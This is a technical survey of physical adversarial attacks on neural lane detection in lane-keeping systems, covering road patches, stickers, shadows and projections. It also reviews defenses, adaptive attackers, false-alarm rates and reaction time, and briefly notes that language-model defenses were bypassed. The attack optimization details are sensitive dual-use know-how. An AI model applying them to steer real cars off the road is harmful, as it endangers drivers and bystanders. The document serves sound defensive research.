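# Defenses for lane detection against adversarial road markings and patches

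## How lane-keeping systems are attacked through the road surface

A lane-keeping system is a driver assistance function that continuously steers a car to hold it in its lane. Tesla, General Motors, Toyota, Honda and Volvo all sell cars with one, and many research papers call it automated lane centering (ALC). The engineering society SAE classes it as Level 2 driving automation, meaning that the car steers but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The usual sensor is a front camera, and the best-performing systems use a neural network to find the lane lines in its images. Since 2019, security researchers have shown that an attacker can change the look of the road surface with a printed patch, a few stickers or a pattern of light, causing the network to make errors that steer the car where the attacker wants. Researchers have proposed defenses at almost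 every stage between the camera and the steering wheel, and what a defense can achieve depends a good deal on its stage.

### From camera frame to steering wheel

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe the typical lane-keeping system as lane detection followed by lateral control and then actuation. The camera delivers frames, about 20 a second in the system they tested. Software crops each frame to the road ahead and passes it to the lane detection model, a neural network that marks points along the left and right lane lines. A least-squares fit then turns each set of points into a smooth polynomial curve. Many lane detection models are recurrent, meaning that they carry information over from earlier frames, because real lane lines change little from one frame to the next.

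Lateral control starts from those two curves. If l(d) and r(d) are the sideways positions of the left and right lines at distance d ahead, the desired path runs halfway between them:

p(d) = ½ [l(d) + r(d)]

A controller then computes the steering angle that will keep the car as close to p(d) as its speed and physical limits allow. An actuator turns the wheel by at most a fixed amount per control step.

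Under this formula, an error of one metre in one lane line moves the desired path by half a metre, and the same error in both lines moves it by a full metre. No later step in this design checks the image, so the controller has only the curves. If they are smooth and detected with high confidence but wrong, the controller steers the car smoothly along the wrong path.

### Patches and false markings

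Attackers can corrupt the model's lane curves in two different ways. One is a road patch, a printed or painted area on the road whose pattern an optimization program has tuned to distort the model's output. To a person it looks like dirt or a repair, and the real lane lines remain in plain view. The attack exploits errors peculiar to the model, so a person shown the same image could still trace the lane correctly.

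A false marking is a line or sticker that looks like a real lane line and that the model detects as one. The model is working more or less as designed, since it was built to find lines on asphalt, including worn and broken ones. A driver may also mistake the marking for a real line.

Defenses have to treat patches and false markings differently. An image with a patch in it still shows the true lane, so a better-trained network or a second detector reading the same image may find it. A convincing false marking adds an actual line to the image, so evidence against it has to come from the shape of the lane, earlier frames, a map or another sensor. The distinction is not sharp, since some of the stickers described below were so thin that few people would call them lane lines, but the model still detected them as lane lines.

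### The dirty road patch attack

Most later work on patches refers back to the attack by Sato and colleagues, which they named the dirty road patch. They tested it on openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver assistance software, which owners add to a production car by mounting a dashcam-like device. They assumed a strong attacker who has the same system as the victim, knows how it works inside, and has recorded a drive along the target road.

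The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long, asphalt grey with brighter, stain-like patterns. Lane lines were redrawn on top of any patch that would have covered them, and the stains had to stay darker than the lines. An optimizer adjusted the pattern within those limits so that the system's desired path bent to one side.

An attack counted as successful if it made the car touch the lane line within 2.5 seconds. Lateral deviation is how far the car moves sideways from the path it would have driven without the attack. A centred car touches the line when its deviation reaches (L − C)/2, where L is the width of the lane and C is the width of the car with its mirrors. For a Toyota RAV4 on standard American lanes, this is 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road. The time limit is the average driver reaction time given in a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75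 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 seconds to act on it. These thresholds are modest because they only require the car to begin leaving its lane too fast for an average driver to prevent it, not to crash.

The attack was tested on 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. Each clip was attacked once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. With the faintest patterns, the attack succeeded in 78 of the 80, in 0.903 seconds on average. With two stronger patterns, it succeeded in all 80, in just under 0.89 seconds. Drivers would probably have had no warning. Of 100 people shown still images of an approaching patch, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before it took effect, even with the most visible pattern.

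It is harder to say how much of this would carry over to a real road, because each test reproduced only part of real driving. In the 80 scenarios, software drew the patch into recorded frames and computed how the car would respond. To check whether a printed patch still works when viewed through a real camera, Sato and colleagues built a road at 1:12 scale and pointed the openpilot camera at it. With the patch, openpilot's steering command was 24.5° to the left, compared with 23.4° in the digital design. Without the patch, it was 0.9° to the right. They also ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's steering changes what the camera records next. The car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.

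In the final test, the team drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. There was no patch on the road, and the team fed false lane curves into the system at the model's output, so the result shows how the rest of the car behaves once the model has failed. None of the team's tests combined a full-size printed patch with a moving car.

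The Camry's existing safety features did not prevent the collisions. In *WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper on the same car, Sato, Shen and colleagues report that lane departure warning never activated, because it relies on the same lane detection model as the steering. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten collisions, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never engaged.

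Researchers now commonly test defenses by feeding in the error directly. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) does this on the grounds that only some patches cause a wrong prediction and then unsafe driving. The method is reasonable for testing a steering limit or an emergency brake, but it cannot test a defense that works on the image. Success rates measured on single images are also weak evidence about where the car ends up. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that fooled one component more than 70% of the time had no effect on the driving system as a whole.

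### Why one bad frame is not enough

The actuator's limit on steering changes prevents a single bad frame from moving the car far. In openpilot, the wheel can turn by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, so even if the model outputs a wildly wrong lane in one frame, the wheel has moved by at most 1.25° when the next frame arrives. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 72 km/h this shifts the car by up to 0.3 millimetres, almost a thousand times less than the local-road threshold.

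The attacker has to make the model err in the same direction over many consecutive frames. An average success time of 0.9 seconds corresponds to roughly 18 frames. The car drifts slowly at first and then faster, because the steering angle gradually changes its heading, and the changed heading carries it sideways. At constant speed and a constant steering rate, the deviation grows with the cube of time for small angles. If a defense interrupts the attack halfway through, the car has made only about an eighth of its sideways movement, but it is already pointing the wrong way and has to be steered back.

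Once the car begins to turn, the camera views the patch from a new position, so each later frame depends on how well the attack worked in the earlier ones. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's motion during the optimization and redrew each frame from the displaced viewpoint. Without this step, a patch optimized for random views of a single frame succeeded in none of the scenarios when the patch area was 12 m long and in half of them at 36 m, compared with 66.25% and 100% for the full method.

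Patch size also matters because a longer patch stays in view for more frames. The workshop paper tested separate pieces that covered only part of the area. With about half the area covered, the success rate fell to 93.8% and the average time rose from 0.89 to 1.28 seconds. With 40% covered, the success rate was 76.3% and the average time was 1.63 seconds. Reducing coverage weakens the attack slowly, but it also gives a driver or a defense more time to intervene.

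### Stickers, projections and shadows

False markings have the longer history on real cars. In 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* described small stickers in an intersection that Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, detected as the continuation of a lane line, and the car headed for the oncoming lane. Jing, Tang and colleagues then searched systematically for the least noticeable markings in *Too Good to Be Safe*. A strip one centimetre wide was enough to make the model output a lane line, and at a crossroads their stickers caused a Tesla Model S to move 5.1 m sideways into the oncoming lane.

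The same laboratory had also tried to make a real line disappear. It succeeded only with patches that it judged conspicuous enough for a driver to notice, and it suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and hidden lines. Such training would explain both findings, because a network that recovers a line from faint traces will also detect a false line when an attacker adds similar traces. Retraining the network to ignore those traces risks making it miss worn but genuine lines.

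Tesla said the sticker scenario was not "realistic" and pointed to the driver's duty to take over, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. Jing and colleagues report that Tesla confirmed the stickers' effect on the car but mentioned no plan to fix it.

An intersection suits the attacker because it has no real lane lines to compete with a painted one. Sato and colleagues tested painted lines on roads with real ones, using their 80 scenarios. They drew a solid white line across the area otherwise given to the patch and kept the best of all the positions they tried. The attack succeeded in 2.5% of cases when the area was 12 m long and in 53.75% when it was 36 m long. False markings on well-marked roads therefore look like a minor problem for openpilot only when they are short.

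Attackers can create false lane markings with light instead of paint. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists phantom lanes cast by drones or digital billboards among the known attacks. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated such projections on a Tesla, but Jing and colleagues object that they work only in the dark and are easy for a driver to notice.

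An attack that uses sunlight avoids both drawbacks. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), revised for publication in 2026, presents an attack in which an object beside the road casts a shadow with bright, line-shaped gaps, which the lane detection model mistakes for markings. In simulation, openpilot soon went back to following the real line or the kerb when there was only one bright stripe, but two parallel stripes, which together look like a complete lane, diverted the car. People watching videos of the stripes in clear weather missed them in 80% of trials.

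The road test in that study used a comma 3X, comma.ai's own device, running openpilot 0.9.5 in a 2022 Honda Civic. The car followed the bright stripes out of the mock lane and into cardboard barriers. The marked lane was in a controlled area and was 1.6 m wide, less than half the width of an American highway lane. The test therefore shows that the effect occurs outside a simulator, but not how often it would occur on a public road.

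All these results come from tests of particular software. The Tesla tests used Autopilot version 2018.6.1. The 80 patch scenarios used openpilot 0.7.0, from December 2019, and the simulated crashes used version 0.6.6. When Sato and colleagues tried patches made for one openpilot lane model on two others with different designs, an average of 63% of the attacks still worked. They say they do not know whether Tesla's or General Motors' systems are vulnerable to the patch. The Honda test, the most recent of the road tests, used a production car, but with comma.ai's lane keeping instead of Honda's. Tesla's 2018 software is the only carmaker-supplied system tested in these experiments.

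### Where a defense can act

Software can counter an attack before the image reaches the model, by filtering each frame or searching the road surface for suspicious patches. Sato and colleagues tried five simple filters, and none stopped the attack without impairing normal driving. The model's makers can also train it on attacked images, as Jing and colleagues recommend.

A defense that runs after the model works with curves instead of pixels. It can check whether a reported line is too thin, bends too sharply or has moved too far since the previous frame, and it can compare the model's lines with those of a second detector. It can also use information that the attacker's patch does not alter, such as a stored map, satellite positioning, lidar (a laser scanner that also measures how strongly the road reflects) or the movement of the vehicle ahead. Position errors and ordinary detection errors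 also produce mismatches in such comparisons, as Sato and colleagues point out for maps, so the defense has to distinguish attacks from these errors.

Later in the pipeline, the planner can give less weight to doubtful lines, slow the car or hand control back to the driver. The actuator can then limit steering whatever the cause of the error, which requires no knowledge of how the attack works. However, the limit applies to real curves as well as false ones, so a limit strict enough to stop the car from following a patch may also stop it from following the road.

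## Adaptive attackers, false alarms and the time available to react

A high detection rate is weak evidence that a defense works unless we also know whether the attacks were designed to evade it, how often it raises false alarms on ordinary roads, and how far the car has moved by the time it raises an alarm.

### What an adaptive attacker knows

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat both it and the lane detection model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this attacker precisely with two conditions. The attacker starts work only after the defender has fully specified the defense, and is restricted only by the threat model, which lists what an attacker can know and change. If the defender later repairs the defense, the attacker can study the repair too.

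An adaptive attacker needs more than white-box access to the lane detection model. A white-box attacker can read the network's weights and calculate how each pixel affects its output, but may not know that a separate check runs on that output. Sato and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of openpilot, then optimized the patches against openpilot with no defense added. Replaying those patches against a new defense tests it against an attacker who doesn't know the defense is there. Carlini and Wagner (2017) call this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Their perfect-knowledge adversary knows the defense and its parameters. They also describe an intermediate attacker who knows how the defense was trained but not its parameters, and so has to train a copy and hope that attacks on the copy also work on the original.

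*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes attackers as weaker but more realistic when they do not know the defense. Assuming they do not know it is risky for lane keeping, because an attacker can buy or rent the same car model and reverse-engineer it, and openpilot's code is public, so any defense added to it would be too.

### How earlier defenses failed

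Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture. The usual attack calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error, and alters the image in many small steps in that direction. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient unusable, through rounding, random changes to the image or very long chains of computation. Slightly altered images still caused errors, but the standard attack could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient, or averaged it over the random changes, and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. One of the six transformed images through methods such as cropping and JPEG compression. Its designers had reported accuracy above 60% under attack for the best variants,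 and the new attack reduced it to zero.

Detectors have done no better. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten they studied. One caught 98.5% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't account for it. When Carlini and Wagner included the detector in the optimization that generates the attacks, every attack succeeded, with only about 10% more distortion than an undefended network required. On small colour photographs, even when the attacker didn't account for it, the same detector flagged 40% of normal images in order to catch 70% of attacks.

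By 2020 the designers of nearly all new defenses tested them against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they examined, almost all of which had been tested this way. A common fault in the designers' tests was reusing an attack built for a different defense. One of the thirteen defenses resembles checking a lane against earlier frames. It transcribed the first part of a speech recording separately and raised an alarm if the result did not match the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues optimized the sound so that the two transcripts agreed. They succeeded every time, and the median distortion rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536. An adaptive attacker can try to evade a consistency check by making the errors consistent.

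In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defenses for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

The closest recent evidence on printed patterns comes from cameras that detect people. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed a shirt and trousers with a pattern optimized against several defended detectors together. The clothes hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96% of images, and from each of nine defended versions in more than 64%. They also tested one defense against square patches of increasing size. At the usual size, the defense helped against every patch. When the edges were 1.5 times as long, it still worked well against patches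 made for the undefended detector, but gave no significant benefit against patches made with the defense in mind. This suggests that defenses may also struggle on roads, where a patch can be 36 m long.

### What a road attacker has to satisfy

An attacker on the road works under tighter constraints than the researchers who broke the classifiers, since they could set every pixel of a digital image. The pattern on the asphalt has to do all of the following at once:

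- make the lane detection model report a wrong lane;
- keep the defense from raising an alarm in the same frames;
- survive printing, changes of light, and a camera that sees it from changing distances and angles;
- keep working as the car moves sideways and views the pattern from positions that the attack itself has caused.

The attacker also must choose one pattern in advance and cannot adjust it as the car approaches. Disguising the pattern as dirt further limits the patterns available.

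These demands can conflict, and some defenses exploit the conflict. *DisPatch* (2025), which finds and repairs suspicious areas of an image, was tested against patches that were also optimized to escape the repair step. When this goal was given more weight, the defense found fewer patches, but the patches also did less harm. At one setting, the undefended detector still scored 0.761 out of 1, and the defense raised the score above 0.9. *AdROD* (2026), a defense for object detection in driving, compares the responses of several generated versions of the detection network. Optimizing patches to draw similar responses from all the versions made them no stronger against the defense.

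Both results come from the defenses' own designers. The adaptive tests that Tramèr and colleagues overturned were also run by the designers of the defenses being tested. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful bypass refutes a defense, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed adaptive attack is therefore encouraging but not conclusive, unless the defense is certified. The defender also cannot count on the optimization taking too long, because the attacker can take as long as needed to prepare the pattern.

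For lane keeping, the most informative number would be the largest lateral deviation an attacker can cause without triggering the alarm, for instance by bending the reported lane very gradually. A check that attackers can evade is still worth having if it limits that deviation to a few centimetres.

### False alarms per hour of driving

At 20 frames a second, a camera produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a check that wrongly flags 1% of them makes 720 errors an hour. Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours, or 7.2 million frames, would require an error rate of about 1.4 in 10 million frames if errors in different frames were independent.

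False flags in consecutive frames are not independent, because the frames show almost the same stretch of road. If a tar seam or a low sun makes the check wrongly flag one frame, it will probably do the same in the next twenty. At 20 frames per second, the 720 flagged frames might then be 36 one-second episodes, which a driver would experience as 36 alarms.

Waiting for several flagged frames in a row is also much less effective when errors are correlated. If errors were independent, a 1% rate per frame would produce five in a row about once in 140,000 hours. If they come in one-second episodes, a five-frame rule still gives 36 false alarms an hour. Errors also cluster by place, so a commuter may get a false alarm at the same bridge every morning.

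Converting a false-alarm rate per frame into a number of alarms requires knowing how the errors cluster. Rates per hour or per kilometre, measured on continuous drives, reflect the alarms a driver would notice. At 72 km/h, one false alarm in 100 hours is one in 7,200 km.

Few tests are long enough to support such a figure. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) present a detector for blurred or electronically disturbed camera images in self-driving systems, and report no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. Even if the samples were independent, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 0.17%, or some 120 flagged frames an hour. Showing with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours would take about 300 hours of driving without one.

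A low false alarm rate may still leave nearly every alarm false. If a attacks occur per hour of driving, the defense catches a share d of them, and false alarms come at a rate of f per hour, then the share of alarms that are real is

d·a / (d·a + f)

If a car meets an attack once in a million hours (a figure chosen only for illustration), and the defense catches 99% of attacks with one false alarm in 100 hours, then about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that people still have no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same problem in a detector of malicious computer commands and recommends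 that human analysts sift through the alarms, which nobody can do in a moving car.

The response to an alarm thus has to be safe on an ordinary road, because the car will nearly always carry it out there. Steering slightly more gently may be safe enough, but braking hard on a motorway is not. An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on driving AI, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) count forcing a vehicle to fall back on its human operator as an attack in itself.

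### Less than half a second to respond

The dirty road patch took the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average. A defense has less than half that time to detect the attack and start correcting, because the car keeps moving outwards for a while after the steering reverses.

If the road is straight, the speed is constant, and the attack turns the steering wheel at the actuator's maximum rate, the car's lateral deviation after time t is k·t³/6, where k depends on the car and its speed. If the car touches the line at time T, its initial distance from the line is therefore k·T³/6.

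If the defense reverses the steering at time t₁, at the same maximum rate, the wheel takes another t₁ to return to straight ahead. At that point the car is still heading outwards. Steering the other way for a further √2·t₁ brings it parallel to the lane. By then the deviation has reached (1 + 2√2/3)·k·t₁³, or about 1.94·k·t₁³. The car stays within the available room only if t₁ is at most 0.44·T.

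When T is 0.9 seconds, the correction has to begin within 0.4 seconds, or eight camera frames. A rule that waits for five flagged frames in a row uses more than half of that time. Computing time matters much less, at least for a small detector. The one Sahu and colleagues built takes 0.16 milliseconds per check on a workstation graphics card, and frames arrive every 50 milliseconds.

An alarm also does not give the controller the position of the real lane. To steer back, the software needs another estimate of the lane, or at least a record of where the lines were before the attack. If it has neither and only straightens the wheel after 0.4 seconds, the car keeps drifting and crosses a highway lane line about a quarter of a second later than it would have with no defense.

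Handing control to the driver is harder still. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the figure Sato and colleagues use, the software would have to begin straightening the wheel within about 0.22 seconds to keep the car in a highway lane until the driver starts to act. That leaves four frames for detection and no room for the driver's own correction. A weaker attack that moves the car more slowly relaxes all these limits.

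### What to ask of a defense

A map check works only if the map and the vehicle's estimated position are correct, and comparing cameras works only if the attack does not affect them all in the same way. If an attacker can easily violate the condition a defense depends on, a high detection rate offers little protection.

Sahu and colleagues state that their attackers did not know about the detector, so they did not test an adaptive attack against it. They argue that such an attack would require extremely precise sound or radio signals, which is plausible for the attacks they studied. A printed patch does not need that precision in real time, so the argument does not apply to road markings.

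A defense needs to be tested in a closed loop while switched on, because results for a detector alone may not predict how the vehicle behaves. Shen and colleagues simulated attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that results for the sign detector often contradicted results for the whole vehicle. Sahu and colleagues tested their attacks in a closed-loop simulation but tested their attack detector only on recorded images, so their results do not show whether an alarm would have come in time to prevent a crash.

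Defenses can impair normal driving through false alarms or excessive caution. Sahu and colleagues compared two driving systems on the same 1,130 m simulated route. Attacks generally did less harm to the one with a built-in safety controller. But even without an attack, that system drove slowly and made unnecessary stops, so it covered only 74% of the route before time ran out. The system without the controller finished the route.

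## Input filtering, adversarial training and robustness benchmarks for lane models

The cheapest defenses need no new sensor, map or driving logic. A carmaker can filter each camera frame before it reaches the lane detection model, or train the model to tolerate attacked images. Either way, the model still has to find the true lane while the patch is in view.

### Five filters that left the patch intact

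Sato and colleagues tested five filters that work with any lane detection model and need no retraining:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail;
- bit-depth reduction, which cuts the 256 brightness levels of each colour to between 128 and 4;
- Gaussian noise, a small random value added to every pixel;
- median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of a surrounding square, 5 to 20 pixels a side;
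- an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image to a short code and rebuilds it, ideally without anything foreign to its training images.

Each filter was tested at several strengths on the same 80 scenarios, with and without the patch. Strong settings made the attack succeed less often, but they also made the car leave its lane on clean roads. At settings where the car always stayed in its lane without the patch, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases, so each filter stopped at most one of the 80 attacks.

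The filters failed because they were designed for a different attack. The classic attack on an image classifier changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. These changes work only in exact combination, which slight noise or compression can ruin. A road patch consists of visible stains that are large compared with anything the filters remove. The strongest noise in the test had a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range, which falls to 0.5% when the noise is averaged over a stain of 100 pixels. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and preserves each block's average brightness fairly well, so a stain that fills several blocks survives.

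Lane lines are also narrower than the stains, so making a filter strong enough to remove the attack usually means erasing the lines first. A painted line is about 12 cm wide and an American highway lane is 3.6 m wide, so where the lane spans 150 pixels of the image, the line spans five. A median blur over 15 by 15 pixels erases the line, which fills only a third of the square, but leaves a stain 20 pixels across.

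A printed pattern has already remained effective through larger image changes than these filters make. Sato and colleagues tested a miniature patch under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux, and openpilot's steering command stayed between 20° and 25° to the left. Across 45 camera positions, it stayed between 23° and 26° to the left. The camera's automatic exposure helped the attack by evening out the changes in brightness.

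The filters failed even though Sato and colleagues had not adapted the patches to them. A better filter would also have to withstand patches optimized through the filter.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average error on labelled images small. Adversarial training instead makes the error small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

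min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct lane lines, f_θ the network with weights θ, and ℓ the error. δ is the attacker's change to the image, chosen from the set S of allowed changes. The inner maximization searches for the change that causes the largest error in the current network, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

Software can only approximate the inner maximum. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), a stepwise gradient attack well known from work on image classifiers, which projects the result back into S after each step. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

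The choice of S, the set of allowed changes to the image, matters most. For image classifiers, S often allows every pixel to change by a few brightness levels out of 256. A road attacker cannot change the sky or the car ahead, but can change the asphalt a great deal. To protect against road patches, a developer has to alter the formula in three places.

**The error.** An attack on a classifier lowers the probability of the correct label, whereas an attack on a lane detection model has to change the shape of a curve. The obvious target would be the steering angle, but Sato and colleagues found that the controller contains steps through which no gradient passes. They optimized the bend of the detected lane instead. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, devised a target that also works for other network designs, the expected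 road centre. For a network that gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a line, it is

c = (1 / KH) Σ_k Σ_j Σ_i i · P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that line k passes through column i of row j, K is the number of lines and H the number of rows. With columns measured as a fraction of image width, c is 0.5 when the road is centred. The attacker raises c to pull the car right and lowers it to pull the car left.

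The adversarial pattern p lies flat on the road, so it takes up many pixels when it is near the camera and few when it is far away. Because p has to be effective at every distance, the optimizer must adjust it in road coordinates and use software to render it into each frame.

**The sequence.** The frames depend on each other because steering moves the camera. If s_t is the car's position and heading at frame t, R draws the road and the pattern from that viewpoint, and g describes how the car responds to the detected lane, the problem becomes

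min_θ E [ max_(p∈P) Σ_t ℓ(f_θ(x_t), y_t) ], with x_t = R(p, s_t) and s_(t+1) = g(s_t, f_θ(x_t))

P is the set of patterns the attacker can put on the road. The correct answer y_t also changes, because the true lane looks different when viewed from a displaced car.

Full adversarial training would take a great deal of computation. Sato and colleagues note that generating an attack typically takes thousands of optimization steps, and training would require fresh attacks for many road scenes each time the weights changed appreciably. Developers therefore have to take shortcuts, such as using fewer steps or single frames, that an attacker preparing one patch for one road doesn't need.

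### Adversarial training on lane networks

*Securing the Lane* (2025), a study from Graz University of Technology, compared adversarial training, Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur as defenses against patches. It tested them in the MetaDrive driving simulator on two lane detection networks, RESA and SCNN, and two general-purpose networks, ERFNet and ResNet50. Adversarial training and Gaussian noise both significantly reduced the attacks' success without loss of accuracy, but blur gave disappointing results.

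The result for noise appears to contradict that of Sato and colleagues. However, they added noise to the input of an already trained network, and a network trained with noise can tolerate much more of it. The patches may also have differed. In an earlier study of the same four networks in MetaDrive, Blazevic, Toch and Basic (2024) examined patch attacks on pre-processed input data. A pattern inserted at that point does not have to remain effective after being printed and captured by a camera, and is probably easier for noise to disrupt. If the 2025 patches were of this kind, the success of noise against them would be weak evidence that it works against printed patches.

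The value of the adversarial training result depends on whether the attacker optimized new patches against the hardened networks. Old patches may fail simply because any retraining changes the weights. Even a good result against new patches would not provide the guarantee that a certified defense does. Developers can also train a second network to check the lane detection model's lines, but it too has to learn from examples of attacks. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) proposes one such verifier.

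All such training assumes that the attacks in training resemble those on the road. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied PGD adversarial training to two lane detection models and then tested them on simulated shadows, reflections, tyre marks and traffic. The training improved accuracy by less than 1.5%, about as little as simple methods such as blanking out parts of the training images. This evidence is indirect, because shadows and tyre marks are not attacks, but it suggests that making a model resistant to optimized noise does not also make it resistant to large, line-like shapes.

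Training on a narrow set P also leaves a network vulnerable to attacks outside that set. For example, a network trained only on dirty road patches, whose stains are darker than the lane lines, has not been trained to reject the bright false lines an attacker could paint. Tests on person detectors showed that patch size matters too. A developer can widen P to include bright lines, but this trains the network to rely less on the features that mark real lanes.

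### Four designs of lane detection model

Some networks might resist attacks better because of the way they represent a line. Sato and Chen's 2021 study compared one model from each of the four main designs:

- Segmentation models, here SCNN, decide for every pixel whether it belongs to a lane line. Jing and colleagues found this design in a Tesla Model S.
- Row-wise models, here UltraFast, pick one position per line in each row of the image. They need much less computation, and UltraFast can process over 300 frames a second.
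- Curve-fitting models, here PolyLaneNet, output the coefficients of a polynomial directly. openpilot uses this design, which is light enough for a device like a smartphone.
- Anchor-based models, here LaneATT, start from a set of straight candidate lines and predict how far the real line departs from each.

All four models were trained on the same data, which the trucking company TuSimple released for a 2017 lane detection contest. Sato and Chen first measured accuracy on still images from that contest, with 60 attacks. They then connected each model to openpilot's steering software and simulated 40 attacks on real highway recordings, redrawing each frame as the car moved. The threshold for success was again 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds. The attacker had full knowledge of the model when designing patches, but for drawn lines could only submit images and observe the output while searching for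 the best start, end and width.

| Design | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with patch | Patch success when steering | Drawn-line success when steering | Failures without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based | LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 78% | 90% | 20% |
| Segmentation | SCNN | 89% | 58% | 78% | 58% | 30% |
| Row-wise | UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Curve-fitting | PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 48% | 30% | 5% |

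The success rates count only shifts in the intended direction. The last column gives the share of unattacked runs in which the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path.

PolyLaneNet, the least accurate model on clean images, was the hardest to attack when used for steering. LaneATT, the most accurate, was the easiest to attack or tied for easiest. Sato and Chen suspect that LaneATT's straight candidate lines make it prone to follow a straight painted line, though it may also have overfitted to TuSimple's bright, high-contrast images. PolyLaneNet had an advantage in the test because it tends to predict straight lines and highways are mostly straight. A model that ignored the image and always reported a straight lane would do even better on this test, but it would fail on curves.

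PolyLaneNet is also weaker than the table suggests. When Sato and Chen counted a shift in either direction as a success, lines optimized against PolyLaneNet succeeded against it in 48% of cases, while lines optimized against LaneATT succeeded against it in 90%. For patches, the rates were 78% and 88%. An attack optimized against a network should work at least as well on it as one transferred from another network. When it does not, the optimizer has missed stronger attacks, as happened with several of the classifier defenses described earlier.

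openpilot provides a second reason for doubt about curve-fitting models. It belongs to the same family, and the dirty road patch defeated it almost every time. With one model per design, the study cannot separate the effect of the design from that of training data or network size. Nor did any of the four come close to safe. A carmaker gains little protection by switching from one family to another.

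In the table, patches moved LaneATT and SCNN equally often, but drawn lines succeeded 90% of the time against one and 58% against the other. Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't reliably predict resistance to another, so developers have to use both in adversarial training and testing. Sato and Chen suggest that encrypting a model's weights would help, since full knowledge of the model made patches more effective. Encryption would do little against drawn lines, because the attacker didn't need the weights to make them.

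### Why benchmark scores misjudge driving

Researchers usually judge a lane detection model by the TuSimple contest's two scores, accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of sampled image rows in which the detected point lies within 20 pixels of the true line. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detected lines that are correct) and recall (the share of real lines that the model finds). A line is correct if at least 85% of its points are within the 20-pixel limit.

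Neither score measures how an error affects steering. If the model shifts both lines slightly to the left, the car moves over by a fixed amount, but if it bends the lines, the car keeps turning. The shift can exceed the 20-pixel limit in every row, while the bend can stay within it in most rows. Under the patch attack, SCNN output heavily curved lines and still scored higher than PolyLaneNet, whose lines ran roughly parallel to the real ones. The scores also weight distant and near points equally, although near points matter more for steering. In the standard contest scoring, a neighbouring lane's lines count as much as those of the car's own lane.

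Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, proposed measuring the car's path instead. Their end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD) is the greatest distance between the car and the lane centre in a closed-loop test:

E2E-LD = max_(t≤T) |L_t − C_t|

L_t is the car's sideways position at time t, C_t is the lane centre's sideways position, and T was one second, or 20 frames. The values are relative to the lane centre, not to the car's path without an attack, so they differ somewhat from lateral deviation as other studies measure it.

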